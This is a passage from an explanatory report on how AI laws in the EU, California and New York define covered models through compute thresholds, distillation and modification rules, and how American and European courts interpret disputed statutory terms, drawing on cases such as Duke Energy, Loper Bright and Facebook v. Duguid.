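Four invented models show how these lines work together. The first is a small multimodal model, which handles images as well as text. A start-up trains the second with investors' money. The third belongs to a rich company. A separate firm makes the fourth by *distillation*, which means training a smaller model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a great many questions. Here the stronger model is the rich company's.

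| Model | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small multimodal model, 5×10^23 FLOP, maker's revenue $2 million | General-purpose | Not covered | Not covered |
| Start-up's model, 3×10^25 FLOP, revenue $20 million | General-purpose, systemic risk presumed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Rich company's model, 2×10^26 FLOP, revenue $8 billion | General-purpose, systemic risk presumed | Frontier model, large frontier developer | The same, if the model has a link to New York |
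| Distilled model, 5×10^24 FLOP, maker's revenue $50 million | General-purpose, systemic risk depends on ability | Not covered | Not covered |

The maker of the small multimodal model must document it for the firms that build on it and publish a summary of its training data, though an open-source release would remove some of this work. The start-up has the full set of European duties and none under the two American laws. Its best hope in Europe is to argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced, which should be a strong argument in late 2026.

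The distilled model is the hardest to classify. Even if it is nearly as good as its teacher model, it stays below every threshold except the lowest, because the 2×10^26 operations used to train the teacher don't count towards its total. The operations used to generate the teacher's answers do count if the answers are private. Under the AI Act, the distilled model still has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, because the computing threshold only creates a presumption. But the European Commission says that, for now, only the computing thresholds trigger the duty to notify. The firm could therefore have Europe's heaviest duties without having to tell anyone, and perhaps without knowing it.

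If the rich company had distilled the model itself, the answer might change. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the first big training run as part of the same model, and it mentions distillation among the techniques that make the boundaries hard to draw. On that reading, the small model would have the same status as the large one.

The first version of the RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the smaller one cost more than $5 million. At $2 an hour, the fourth model would have cost about $6.9 million and been covered. The final act has no rule on distillation and, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes, follows California's definition of covered models.

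### Changing someone else's model

Many companies start from a model that someone else trained. The AI Act anticipates that such a company might become a provider itself but doesn't say when. According to the European Commission, this happens when the company's changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign is that the changes took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick points out that the rule applies only to companies other than the model's original provider.

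Suppose a legal software firm licenses the start-up's 3×10^25 FLOP model and trains it further on court decisions, using 2×10^24 FLOP. That is about 7 percent of the original training compute, so the firm isn't a provider. If it used 1.2×10^25 FLOP, or 40 percent, it would become one. Because the original model has systemic risk, the firm's version would be presumed to have it too, and the firm would have to notify the Commission.

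The threshold is a fraction because the same retraining takes more operations on a bigger model. A fixed number would penalize firms for choosing to modify larger models. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold.

The firm may not know how much computing power the original took, since developers often keep the figure secret. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3×10^24 for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, this makes the firm's legal position depend on what its supplier chooses to publish. A firm that uses 5×10^24 to modify the rich company's 2×10^26 model isn't a provider if it knows the original figure, because it has used only 2.5 percent of that amount. If it can't learn or estimate the figure, the same work puts it over the substitute threshold and makes it the provider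 of a model with systemic risk.

The fraction is also a poor measure of some of the changes that matter most. Removing a model's safety training takes very little retraining but would surely alter the model's systemic risk. A regulator could therefore call a firm that did this a provider under the Commission's underlying test, even though the firm was far below the one-third threshold.

California and New York have no modification rule, so responsibility for a modified model depends on their definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", which don't fit together well. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and releases it, and a second company adds 2×10^25 of reinforcement learning. Both states count the original run along with later modifications, so the total is 1.1×10^26 and the result is a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used,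 or intends to use" that much computing power on the model, and neither company has. Read literally, the laws give nobody any duties for this model because it has no frontier developer.

A regulator could reply that the definition of the developer refers back to the counting rule, which includes the original run, so all 1.1×10^26 operations should count toward the second company's total. This reading fits the purpose of the law better in that case. But if a graduate student in California downloaded a free copy of a 2×10^26 model and spent an afternoon fine-tuning it, she would also become a frontier developer and have to publish a transparency report before sharing the result. Legislators said they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, so they can hardly have intended that. In the EU, neither the second company (at 22 percent) nor the student would normally be a provider.

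### Is computing power a good stand-in for danger?

Legislators chose computing power because it usually increases with a model's ability, and more able models are usually more dangerous. Distillation weakens the link between computing power and ability, as the fourth model shows, and two other developments weaken it further.

Reasoning at run time can make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Many current models write out long chains of working before they answer, and do better on hard problems the longer they work. If a quick answer takes 500 tokens and a worked one takes 50,000, the second uses about a hundred times as much computing power with the same parameters. A user can go further by running many copies at once and keeping the best answer. None of this counts towards any of the thresholds, because it happens after training, although the compute used to teach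 a model to reason this way does count. So two models with the same training compute can differ greatly in what they can do, depending on how much their users are willing to spend.

The other is that researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer training operations. Suppose the number needed falls by two-thirds every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1×10^25 in two years and 1.2×10^24 in four, too few to trigger even the EU's presumption. A fixed threshold will therefore miss more of the models that matter over time, and as chips get faster and budgets grow, more and more unremarkable models will pass 10^26.

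Narrow models can be dangerous too. A model trained only on genetic sequences might help someone design a pathogen. California's law wouldn't cover it at any size because it isn't a foundation model, and it would fail the Commission's test for a general-purpose model because it doesn't generate language, images or video. The 2023 federal order set a separate threshold for biological data to address this problem, but neither state copied it.

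Defenders of computing thresholds mostly accept these points. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but still considers it the best available, because it is a single number that developers can estimate fairly easily. A model's abilities can't be tested before it exists, but a company planning a training run of several months has to reserve chips first, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. That gives the company time to prepare and allows a regulator to learn about the model while it is still in training.

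A model's score on an ability test depends on how hard the testers try to get the best out of it, and publishing a test encourages developers to train for it. The June 2026 order avoids the second problem by keeping its tests secret, so developers can't tell for themselves whether they are covered.

The strongest defense of a compute threshold is that it only has to pick out the models worth examining, and the examination can then find out which are dangerous. This defense fits the EU's system quite well, because crossing the threshold starts a process in which the provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can also add models below the threshold. It fits California and New York much less well, because there the threshold is the only test. Their duties are light enough that covering a harmless model places little burden on its developer. The bigger problem is that the state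 may never learn about a dangerous model below the threshold.

### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure, *perplexity*, for the common limits on development he wanted AI companies to adopt, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on laboratories to agree on limits to how smart AI may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Both proposals are for agreements between companies, but a legislature looking for a better threshold could also use perplexity.

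Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts the next token, as Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, explains. The tester gives the model a text it hasn't seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. If the probabilities are p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For a text of four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. On average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity.

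Perplexity measures the result of training, so a developer can't avoid the limit by finding a method that needs fewer operations, as it could with a limit on operations. But the number depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. If another model split the same passage into two tokens and gave the whole passage the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity would be 8, even though it predicted the passage equally well. Companies would have to agree on a common unit, such as perplexity per character, before they could compare results.

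Perplexity would also miss much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could use it to keep improving a model that had reached the perplexity limit. The 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds at least include reinforcement learning. Perplexity also doesn't capture reasoning at run time, and a small distilled model could write excellent code while predicting novels and newspapers rather badly.

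## How courts decide what near-synonyms mean

A developer can calculate whether its training run passed 10^26 operations. But most scope definitions depend on words, and if a company and a regulator read a word differently, a judge may have to choose between the two readings. American and European judges use different methods, and the method matters most when a law uses near-synonyms.

### The order of work in an American court

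Judges start with the statute's own definitions, which replace the everyday meanings of the words they define. A company that only resells hiring software can therefore be a "developer" in Colorado. A definition can still be disputed, because its own words need interpreting too. Uber and California's DMV relied on the same definition of "autonomous technology" but disagreed about whether it covered a car with a person watching the road.

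If a statute doesn't define a word, the judge asks what it ordinarily meant when legislators passed the law, and often consults a dictionary. If the context shows that the word is technical, the judge uses its technical meaning instead. In a law for AI developers, for example, "weights" are numbers inside a model.

When the ordinary meaning still leaves two possibilities, the judge looks at the rest of the statute and applies *canons of construction*, which are presumptions about what statutes mean. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, stresses that a statute's text and context can rebut any of them. Most canons are assumptions about how legislators use language, but some favor a particular outcome, such as acquitting a defendant when a criminal law is unclear.

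In practice the steps overlap, and judges often consult context and dictionaries together. Most American AI laws are state laws, so state courts will usually have the final say on what those laws mean, but these courts use much the same methods. Colorado's code includes part of the sequence, requiring courts to follow common usage unless a word has a technical meaning or a statutory definition.

### An invented hospital law

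Suppose a state passes a Hospital Technology Act with no definitions and three main rules:

- Section 4 requires a hospital to post a notice wherever it uses an automated system.
- Section 9 requires it to keep someone on duty who can shut down any delivery robot, surgical robot or autonomous system. A manager who knowingly breaks this rule commits a crime.
- Section 12 requires it to keep records on every automated or autonomous system for two years.

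One hospital uses a program that assigns nurses to shifts by rules the head nurse wrote. The hospital has posted the notice and kept the records, but nobody on the night shift knows how to shut the program down. A prosecutor charges the manager under section 9, arguing that "automated" and "autonomous" mean the same thing. The manager's lawyer agrees that the program is automated but denies that it is autonomous.

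Ordinary meaning helps the manager a little, because "autonomous" suggests self-government and this program only follows instructions. But many people use the two words interchangeably, so the judge turns to the canons of interpretation.

| Canon | What a court presumes | Effect in the manager's case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent usage | A word has the same meaning throughout a statute | "Automated" means the same in sections 4 and 12, which doesn't settle what "autonomous" means |
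| Material variation | Different words in a statute have different meanings | Two meanings |
| Surplusage | Every word in a statute adds something | Two meanings, because otherwise "or autonomous" in section 12 adds nothing |
| Words known by their neighbors (*noscitur a sociis*) | The words around a term narrow or clarify it | Two meanings, because section 9 lists "autonomous system" after two kinds of robot |
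| Related statutes read together (*in pari materia*) | Laws on the same subject use words in the same way | One meaning, if the state's vehicle law, like California's testing rules, defines an "autonomous vehicle" as one with an "automated driving system" |
| Settled common-law meaning | Legislators who use a term with a settled meaning in judge-made law intend that meaning | None, because neither word has one |
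| Lenity | An ambiguous criminal law favors the defendant | Two meanings, because that reading acquits the manager |

Four canons support two meanings and one supports a single meaning, but judges don't decide by counting canons. The surplusage argument is fairly weak, because a cautious drafter might write "automated or autonomous" just to avoid a gap, and the Supreme Court has accepted that "redundancies are common in statutory drafting." The vehicle law is weak evidence for a single meaning, since it concerns roads and has little to do with hospitals.

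The neighboring words are the best evidence. Stopping a robot can prevent an injury, but stopping a shift schedule at three in the morning would protect nobody. The manager should win, mainly because section 9 seems meant to protect people from injury.

Material variation can also show that two words differ in meaning without showing how. Suppose the hospital replaces its program with one that learned to assign shifts from ten years of old schedules. If "autonomous" refers to machines that move, the new program is no more autonomous than the old one. If it refers to software that derives its own rules, the new program qualifies. If the test is whether a person monitors the system, the answer depends on whether the head nurse does so. All three readings give "autonomous" a different meaning from "automated".

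Courts also set aside the presumption when the context shows that legislators chose their words carelessly. If section 4 required a notice beside "each automated system" that named whoever could stop "the autonomous system", both terms would clearly refer to the same system.

Courts apply lenity only after the other tools have failed to settle the meaning, and it doesn't always lead them to give near-synonyms different meanings. If section 9 had exempted hospitals whose systems were autonomous, the manager would want the two words to mean the same thing, and lenity would support that reading. Lenity matters little for the state AI laws described so far, because their main penalties are civil.

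Courts also presume that a list is complete, so mentioning some things excludes the rest. A developer could rely on this presumption in a dispute over which stages of training count under the state laws on frontier models.

A judge who strictly applied the rule against surplusage to New York's RAISE Act would have to give the undefined term "large frontier model" a separate meaning, although the drafters probably just chose their words badly.

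### One definition with two meanings

The presumption of consistent usage can fail even when legislators define a word once and refer back to that definition. The Supreme Court's *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy Corporation* (2007) is the best-known example.

Duke ran 30 coal-fired generating units in North and South Carolina. Between 1988 and 2000 it replaced or redesigned 29 sets of boiler tubes so the units would last longer and could run more hours each day. The federal government sued because Duke hadn't obtained permits for the work.

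Two programs under the Clean Air Act applied to a power plant that underwent a "modification". The first required the plant to use the best available pollution controls, and the second required a permit. Congress defined the word for the first program as a physical or operational change that "increases the amount of any air pollutant emitted", and adopted that definition for the second by cross-reference.

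The definition of "modification" didn't specify whether to measure emissions per hour or per year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used kilograms per hour for the first program and tons per year for the second. Suppose a unit emits 100 kilograms of a pollutant per hour and runs 12 hours a day, or 438 metric tons a year. With new tubes, it emits the same amount per hour but runs 16 hours a day, or 584 tons a year. This isn't a modification under the first program because the hourly rate hasn't changed, but it could be one under the second because annual emissions rise by 146 tons.

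The appeals court held that a shared statutory definition created an "effectively irrebuttable" presumption that the same test applied. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back. Justice Souter wrote that most words have several shades of meaning, and that a term may work differently in programs with different aims, even when they share a definition, if that definition is general enough.

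Justice Thomas objected to this part of the opinion. He accepted that a repeated word might change meaning with context, but thought a cross-reference was different because Congress had expressly tied the second program to the first one's definition. He also pointed out that the two programs could work with a single test, since the EPA had recently proposed one.

Thomas's rule would be easier for companies to follow, because they could learn a definition once and rely on it throughout the law. Souter's rule fits general definitions better. An AI law might define "training" once, then use it in one section to decide which models are large enough to regulate and in another to decide which data a company must disclose. Paying people to rate a model's answers might reasonably count as training in the second section but not the first. The European Commission's guidelines already use "training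 compute" in two senses, one for each of their two thresholds.

### Whether legislators write the way judges assume

The canons would be easier to justify if they described how legislators write. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) tested whether they do by asking 137 congressional staff members who worked on drafting legislation the same 171 questions. The staff members were split about evenly between the two parties and between the two chambers.

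More than 93 percent of respondents agreed that the "goal" was for a term to have a consistent meaning throughout a statute, but they doubted that Congress achieves it. Different committees draft different parts of a large bill and often don't talk to each other, and 74 percent said that bills combining many subjects were less likely to be consistent than bills on one subject. Only 9 percent said that drafters often or always intend a term to have the same meaning across statutes on unrelated subjects.

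The staff knew about the rule against surplusage and broke it deliberately because repetition can satisfy a politician or interest group that wants its own words in the bill. More than half said drafters rarely or never use dictionaries, but the Supreme Court used them in 225 opinions between 2000 and 2010, compared with 16 in the 1960s.

The canon about neighboring words had more support from the staff. Few recognized its Latin name, but they said they write lists the way it assumes. That is another reason to give more weight to the robots in section 9 than to the repetition in section 12.

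The survey is a limited guide to AI laws because it covers what federal staff said in 2011 and 2012 about their own habits, but the AI laws most likely to reach a court come from California, Colorado and New York. The constitutions of California and Colorado generally restrict a bill to one subject, which should reduce the problem of committees writing in isolation. But even a short AI bill can be inconsistent when its drafters copy terms from several places. SB 53 combines the Stanford researchers' "foundation model" with an "artificial intelligence model" adapted from the OECD's definition of an AI system.

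Judges also compare words in separate statutes. *Cracking the Whole Code Rule* (Krishnakumar, 2021) examined 532 Supreme Court cases from twelve and a half years under Chief Justice Roberts to study this practice. Most of the Court's comparisons involved statutes with no explicit connection, and nearly a third involved statutes on entirely unrelated subjects. Some concerned phrases as common as "because of" or "any", whose meanings probably depend on context. The survey of drafters suggests that Congress rarely aims for consistency across statutes, so many of these comparisons have little basis in how Congress writes laws.

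Krishnakumar would limit the practice to cases with a good reason for it, such as when Congress plainly borrowed one statute's wording for another, or when two related statutes have to work together. Her test gives sensible results for state AI laws. Colorado's privacy rules and its act on automated decisions can both apply to the same loan officer, so a court has reason to read them together. But "consequential" decisions in Colorado and "significant" decisions in California come from different legislatures, so Colorado's choice of a different adjective doesn't show what California's legislators meant.

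### Why use canons that drafters ignore?

Defenders of the canons usually argue that they improve drafting. Justice Antonin Scalia and the legal writer Bryan Garner argued that if everyone knows courts will give a repeated word one meaning, competent drafters will use it consistently. They were equally strict about unnecessary words, arguing that if judges overlook them, legislators have less reason to be careful and the next statute will be worse.

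Gluck and Bressman think that judges' disapproval is unlikely to make drafters use terms more consistently. The staff already wanted to do so, but separate committees and bills assembled in a hurry got in the way, and a judge's disapproval doesn't remove those obstacles. The argument is stronger for a legislature where one office edits every bill.

A better defense of the canons is that they help people who have to obey the law predict how judges will read it. A hospital's lawyer can't ask the legislators what they meant by "autonomous", but she can look up the canons and expect a judge to apply them. On this view, a canon is useful because everyone knows it, whether or not it describes what anyone intended. Scalia and Garner were also cautious about extending the canon of consistent usage to unrelated statutes, where a reader would have no reason to look.

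The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn complained in 1950 that every canon, or rule for interpreting laws, had an opposite, and some pairs do conflict. Suppose a law covers "software or machines that operate without supervision". Under one canon, a phrase at the end of a list applies to everything in it, so the law covers software only if it operates without supervision. Under another, the phrase applies only to the nearest item, so the law covers all software. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has used both, and that the choice depends on details such as punctuation and how similar the listed items are. A company can't be sure in advance which one a judge will prefer.

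Knowing the canons can help drafters avoid using two words where one will do, but the canons are a poor basis for a company's compliance plan. A company whose defense depends on the difference between "automated" and "autonomous" is relying on a presumption that context can easily defeat.

### How the EU's Court of Justice reads a word

The Court of Justice makes the final decision on what EU law means for all member states. National courts refer questions to it, as a German court did in the SCHUFA case. The Court normally gives a term one meaning for the whole Union, whatever the word means in national law, unless the legislation refers to national law for the definition. Lawyers call this *autonomous interpretation*. For example, a French court couldn't use the French law of sales to decide who is the "provider" of an AI system under the AI Act.

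EU laws exist in 24 languages, and every version has equal authority. In *Stauder v. Ulm* (1969), the European Court of Justice considered a scheme that let people on welfare buy cheap butter with a coupon. The German text required the coupon to show the buyer's name. Other versions required only that it refer to the person concerned, which a number could do. The Court held that no single version could decide the matter, considered the scheme's purpose, and chose the reading that didn't force people to identify themselves to a shopkeeper.

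The AI Act's terms can cause similar confusion. In English, a "deployer" uses an AI system, and "operator" is a wider category that also includes providers, importers and distributors. The German version calls the deployer a *Betreiber*, which dictionaries usually translate as "operator", and uses *Akteur* for the wider category. A German company that reads an English summary of the Act could easily misidentify its duties.

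Because EU law exists in many language versions, the presumption that different words carry different meanings is weaker. An English reader might attach great significance to a change from "automated" to "autonomous", but the contrast may be weaker or missing in other languages. The EU Court of Justice therefore relies more on a law's purpose and recitals. In the SCHUFA case, it treated a credit score as a decision partly because the narrower reading would have left applicants without protection.

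The Court also accepts that a word can mean different things in different EU laws. In *Martínez Sala* (1998) it held that "worker" had no single definition because its meaning varied with the area of law. In its draft guidelines on high-risk AI, the European Commission likewise considers that "safety component" has its own meaning in the AI Act, separate from its meaning in product law.

The EU's machinery rules and the AI Act define "safety component" differently. The machinery rules count something as a safety component only if a company sells it separately and the machine could work without it. A camera system built into a robot arm to stop it if a hand comes too close therefore doesn't qualify. The AI Act's definition has neither condition, so the same system can qualify because it performs a safety function. This may help explain why people in Schnitzer and colleagues' study had trouble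 with the term.

The view in the draft guidelines is probably right, because the AI Act has its own definition and a different purpose. But it means a manufacturer has to track two meanings of one term for the same product. The guidelines wouldn't bind the Court, which could still decide that the term should have the same meaning in both laws.

Interpreting laws by their purpose makes loopholes harder to use. Uber's reading of "autonomous" was at least arguable from the words, but it would have had little chance before judges who first asked why California required permits for test cars. The drawback is that a company can read every word of a European law correctly and still misjudge what purpose the Court will see in it.

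### Who has the last word in America

Until 2024, federal agencies often decided what unclear federal statutes meant. Under *Chevron*, a Supreme Court decision from 1984, a judge had to accept an agency's reading if the statute was ambiguous and the reading was reasonable. The majority in the Duke Energy case relied on the same idea and required only that the EPA's reading of "modification" be reasonable.

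*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, using the ordinary tools of interpretation. They may still give weight to an agency's opinion, especially if the agency formed it when the statute was new and has kept to it since. Congress can also expressly let an agency define a term, and the court then checks only that the agency stayed within that power.

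Suppose Congress required a permit for "autonomous" delivery drones and put the Federal Aviation Administration in charge. The agency concludes that a drone is autonomous even if a person monitors it. The term could reasonably be read either way, so before 2024 the agency's reading would probably have stood. Now a drone company can ask a judge to find the best reading, and the agency might lose. A future administration would have less room to change the definition once a court had settled it.

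*Loper Bright* also reaffirmed that a statute's meaning is fixed when legislators enact it. An old definition can still cover new inventions. A judge would ask what the 2020 federal definition of artificial intelligence meant in 2020, and then whether a product built in 2026 fits it.

Under a related canon, if a state law defines AI by citing a specific section of a federal statute, courts presume that it adopted that section as it stood on the day the state law passed. If Congress later modernized its definition, the state law would still use the old one, and a reader who looked up the citation would find the wrong text. If the state law instead refers to a general body of law, the reference includes later changes.

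*Loper Bright* governs how federal courts treat federal agencies, so each state decides how far its own judges defer to state regulators. Colorado's courts consider an agency's reading of a statute but don't have to follow it. But Colorado's legislators expressly let the Attorney General write rules about what "materially influences" a decision, so a court would probably give those rules more weight than an informal opinion.

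That power has limits. The draft rules bring back the phrase "substantial factor". A rejected job applicant could object that courts presume a change of wording means a change of meaning, and that an Attorney General can't restore by rule what the legislature deliberately removed. The employer's best answer is that the phrase no longer has the unusual definition it had in the 2024 act.

### When unclear wording voids a law

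A judge can interpret a law only if its words have some meaning to find. The constitutional guarantee of due process lets a court strike down a law as *void for vagueness* if ordinary people can't tell what it requires, or if officials could enforce it however they liked. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, and they tolerate less when a law affects speech. The word "autonomous" in the hospital law is ambiguous rather than vague, because each reading is fairly clear and the judge only has to pick one.

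Elon Musk's AI company xAI has challenged two state laws as too vague. The first is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, such as the sources of the datasets, how many data points they contain and whether they include personal information. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and published a brief summary the next day.

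xAI argued that the law doesn't define "dataset" or "data point", and that its open-ended list of topics leaves companies guessing how much to disclose. In its request for an injunction, xAI (2026) also complained that it was unclear whether a provision about "whether" datasets contain personal information demands anything beyond "yes" or "no".

On March 4, 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he observed xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty. He also held that a list can give fair warning without being complete. xAI had asked whether the law covers systems that a developer licenses from someone else, but it hadn't claimed to run any.

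The point about the complaint is a good answer to the claim that "dataset" has no meaning, but a weaker answer to the question of how many datasets there are. Engineers who agree about what a dataset is may disagree about whether ten billion web pages, collected over three years, are one dataset or thirty-six monthly ones. The law eases this problem by accepting ranges and estimates for datasets that keep changing, and a company that explained how it had counted would be hard to punish. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge held that the record was "insufficiently developed" to show that xAI would probably win on vagueness. He did not find that the law was clear.

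xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on November 18. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that one of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court hadn't ruled by November 28. The case before Judge Bernal is on hold until it does, and developers must publish their summaries in the meantime.

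The same appeals court had shown on March 12 that vagueness claims can succeed. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) describes its ruling on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, a law protecting children online. The judges narrowed an order blocking the act, but agreed that its limits on the use of children's data and its ban on "dark patterns" (manipulative design) were probably too vague. Those provisions depend on whether a practice is "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and experts disagree about that for almost everything children do online. By contrast, AI companies use the word "dataset" every day, and if AB 2013 survives, that difference will probably be the reason.

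xAI's second suit, filed in April 2026, attacked Colorado's 2024 AI act before it took effect. The company's main complaint was about free speech. It objected to the act's rules on "algorithmic discrimination", which made an exception for systems that increase diversity or redress past discrimination, and xAI (2026) called the act an attempt to "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". It also alleged that the act was unconstitutionally vague, as HR Dive (2026) reported.

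The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, which Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes as a possible start to a federal campaign against state AI laws. On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of all parties, including Colorado's Attorney General. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the pause protects companies from penalties for anything they do until two weeks after the court rules on an injunction. According to HR Dive, xAI would either seek that injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or a new law.

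Colorado replaced the act less than three weeks later, so a court may never decide whether the 2024 wording was too vague. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the litigation was continuing and enforcement was suspended. The obvious target for a vagueness claim against the new act is "materially influence". That claim would be harder to win once the Attorney General's rules are final, because a court deciding whether a law gives fair warning can consider the regulator's published definitions and examples.

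## Earlier technology cases that turned on a definition

Courts have ruled on few of the definitions in AI laws, so the best evidence of how they resolve such disputes comes from cases about older technology. Judges have had to decide what counts as an automatic dialer, whether internet access is a telecommunications service, when an employee's use of a computer counts as hacking, and whether a ride-hailing app is a transport company.

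### Automatic dialers

Noah Duguid kept getting text messages from Facebook warning him that someone had logged in to his account, though he had never had one. After failing to stop the messages, he sued in 2015 on behalf of himself and others in his position. He relied on the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which bans calls and texts to cellphones from an "automatic telephone dialing system", or *autodialer*, unless the recipient has agreed to them. Shanor puts the penalty at up to $1,500 per call in *Supreme Court sides with Facebook in narrowing the federal robocall ban*. A company that sent 100,000 illegal texts could therefore owe up to $150 million.

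The act defines an autodialer as equipment with the capacity "to store or produce telephone numbers to be called ..." and to dial them. A comma separates the phrase about the number generator from the words before it. In 1991 telemarketers had machines that generated numbers at random or in sequence. Facebook's system instead kept a database of numbers and texted the matching one when somebody logged in.

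Duguid argued that the closing phrase limited only the verb "produce". On that reading, any machine that stored numbers and dialed them was an autodialer, wherever the numbers came from. Facebook argued that the phrase also limited "store", so a machine without a number generator could not qualify.

On April 1, 2021, all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion gave three grammatical reasons, according to the official summary in Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). A phrase at the end of a list normally applies to everything in it. The two verbs share one object, "telephone numbers to be called", so it would be odd to apply the phrase to only one of them. And the comma separates the phrase from both verbs, which suggests that it applies to both. SFist's *A Man Went After Facebook for Sending Him an Unwanted Text* (2021) quotes her comparison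 with a teacher who tells students not to "complete or check any homework" for a grade, "using online homework-help websites", which nobody would read as a ban on doing homework.

Duguid's best argument was that a machine has no use for a number generator when storing a number. The Court replied that a machine might, for example, use one to choose the order in which it picks numbers from an existing list, and then store them for later.

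The Court ruled against Duguid partly by quoting a book on interpretation that his lawyer, Bryan Garner, had written with Justice Scalia. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but warned against reducing interpretation to "a series of if-then computations". According to NBC Connecticut, Justice Sotomayor answered in a footnote that judges should check their sense of the language methodically instead of mainly relying on it. In *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon*, Crews (2021) agrees with Alito's doubts about the canon's force.

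The Court also noted that Duguid's reading would cover nearly every smartphone, since smartphones store and dial numbers, and that ordinary people could have faced penalties for speed dialing or sending automatic replies. Congress had been worried about narrower problems, such as random calls to emergency lines, or machines that dialed a business's numbers in sequence and tied up all its lines.

But Facebook's reading left out most of the telemarketing industry and almost all modern equipment, while Duguid's would have covered almost every phone in the country. Shanor describes random dialing as obsolescent and predictive dialing, which calls or texts chosen customers, as dominant. Predictive dialing now falls outside the autodialer ban. When Duguid objected that the number generator was a "senescent technology", the Court answered that only Congress could update the definition.

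The ruling resolved a disagreement between federal appeals courts, which Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the TCPA's Definition of Autodialer* (2021) calls a "contentious circuit split", but the lawsuits continued. The Court had given the example of a generator that puts an existing list in order, and plaintiffs claimed that many marketing systems do this. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in *Borden v. eFinancial* and held that the generator must produce the telephone numbers themselves.

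States responded with different words. Three months after the Supreme Court's ruling, a Florida law began to require written consent for sales calls that use "an automated system for the selection or dialing of telephone numbers". Suppose a gym employee picks 200 people from a list and software texts each of them an offer. The software did the dialing, so the gym needed consent. After a wave of class actions, Florida's legislators changed "or" to "and" in 2023. Because the employee did the selecting, the gym now has a good argument that it doesn't need consent. Oklahoma had copied the original wording in 2022, so a single word separated the two states' rules. (Neither law would have helped Duguid, since Facebook was sending him security alerts and not sales pitches.)

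The same sentence of the 1991 act also bans calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", a phrase that has been much easier to apply to new technology. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that it covers voices generated by AI. The phrase describes what a person hears on the phone, while the definition of an autodialer describes how a machine of 1991 worked. Many AI definitions also describe how a system works or was trained, including the EU's "infers" and California's count of training operations. Colorado's test of whether an output materially influences a decision is closer to the voice phrase.

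### Internet access

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 has two categories that looked distinct when Congress wrote it. A "telecommunications service" transmits information that the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". An "information service" offers a "capability" for doing things with information, such as storing, processing or retrieving it, "via telecommunications". Companies that sell telecommunications services are common carriers, which must charge reasonable rates and let other carriers connect to their networks. The FCC has also tried to use this category to impose net neutrality rules, which bar internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Companies that sell information services have few of these duties.

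A phone call is a telecommunications service and Netflix is an information service, but internet access could be either. In the 1990s, most internet users dialed up through a phone company, which carried the call, and a separate company connected it to the internet, so each service could have its own label. Cable companies then began to sell the transmission and the access as one product, at much higher speeds, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005) describes.

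The dispute in *Brand X* was over the verb "offer". The FCC had decided in 2002 that a cable company offered only internet access, not the transmission used to provide it. The Supreme Court upheld this decision six to three as a "reasonable policy choice", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Reinstates FCC's Decision Classifying Cable Modem Service* (2005). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Says Broadband Cable Lines Need Not Be Shared* (2005) explains that the majority compared the service to a car, whose parts work as a unit, rather than to pets and leashes, which are separate products. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that a cable company offers transmission just as a pizzeria that brings pizzas to people's houses offers delivery.

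The Court had held only that the FCC's reading was reasonable, which left the FCC free to adopt the opposite reading later.

| Year | FCC's classification of internet access | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
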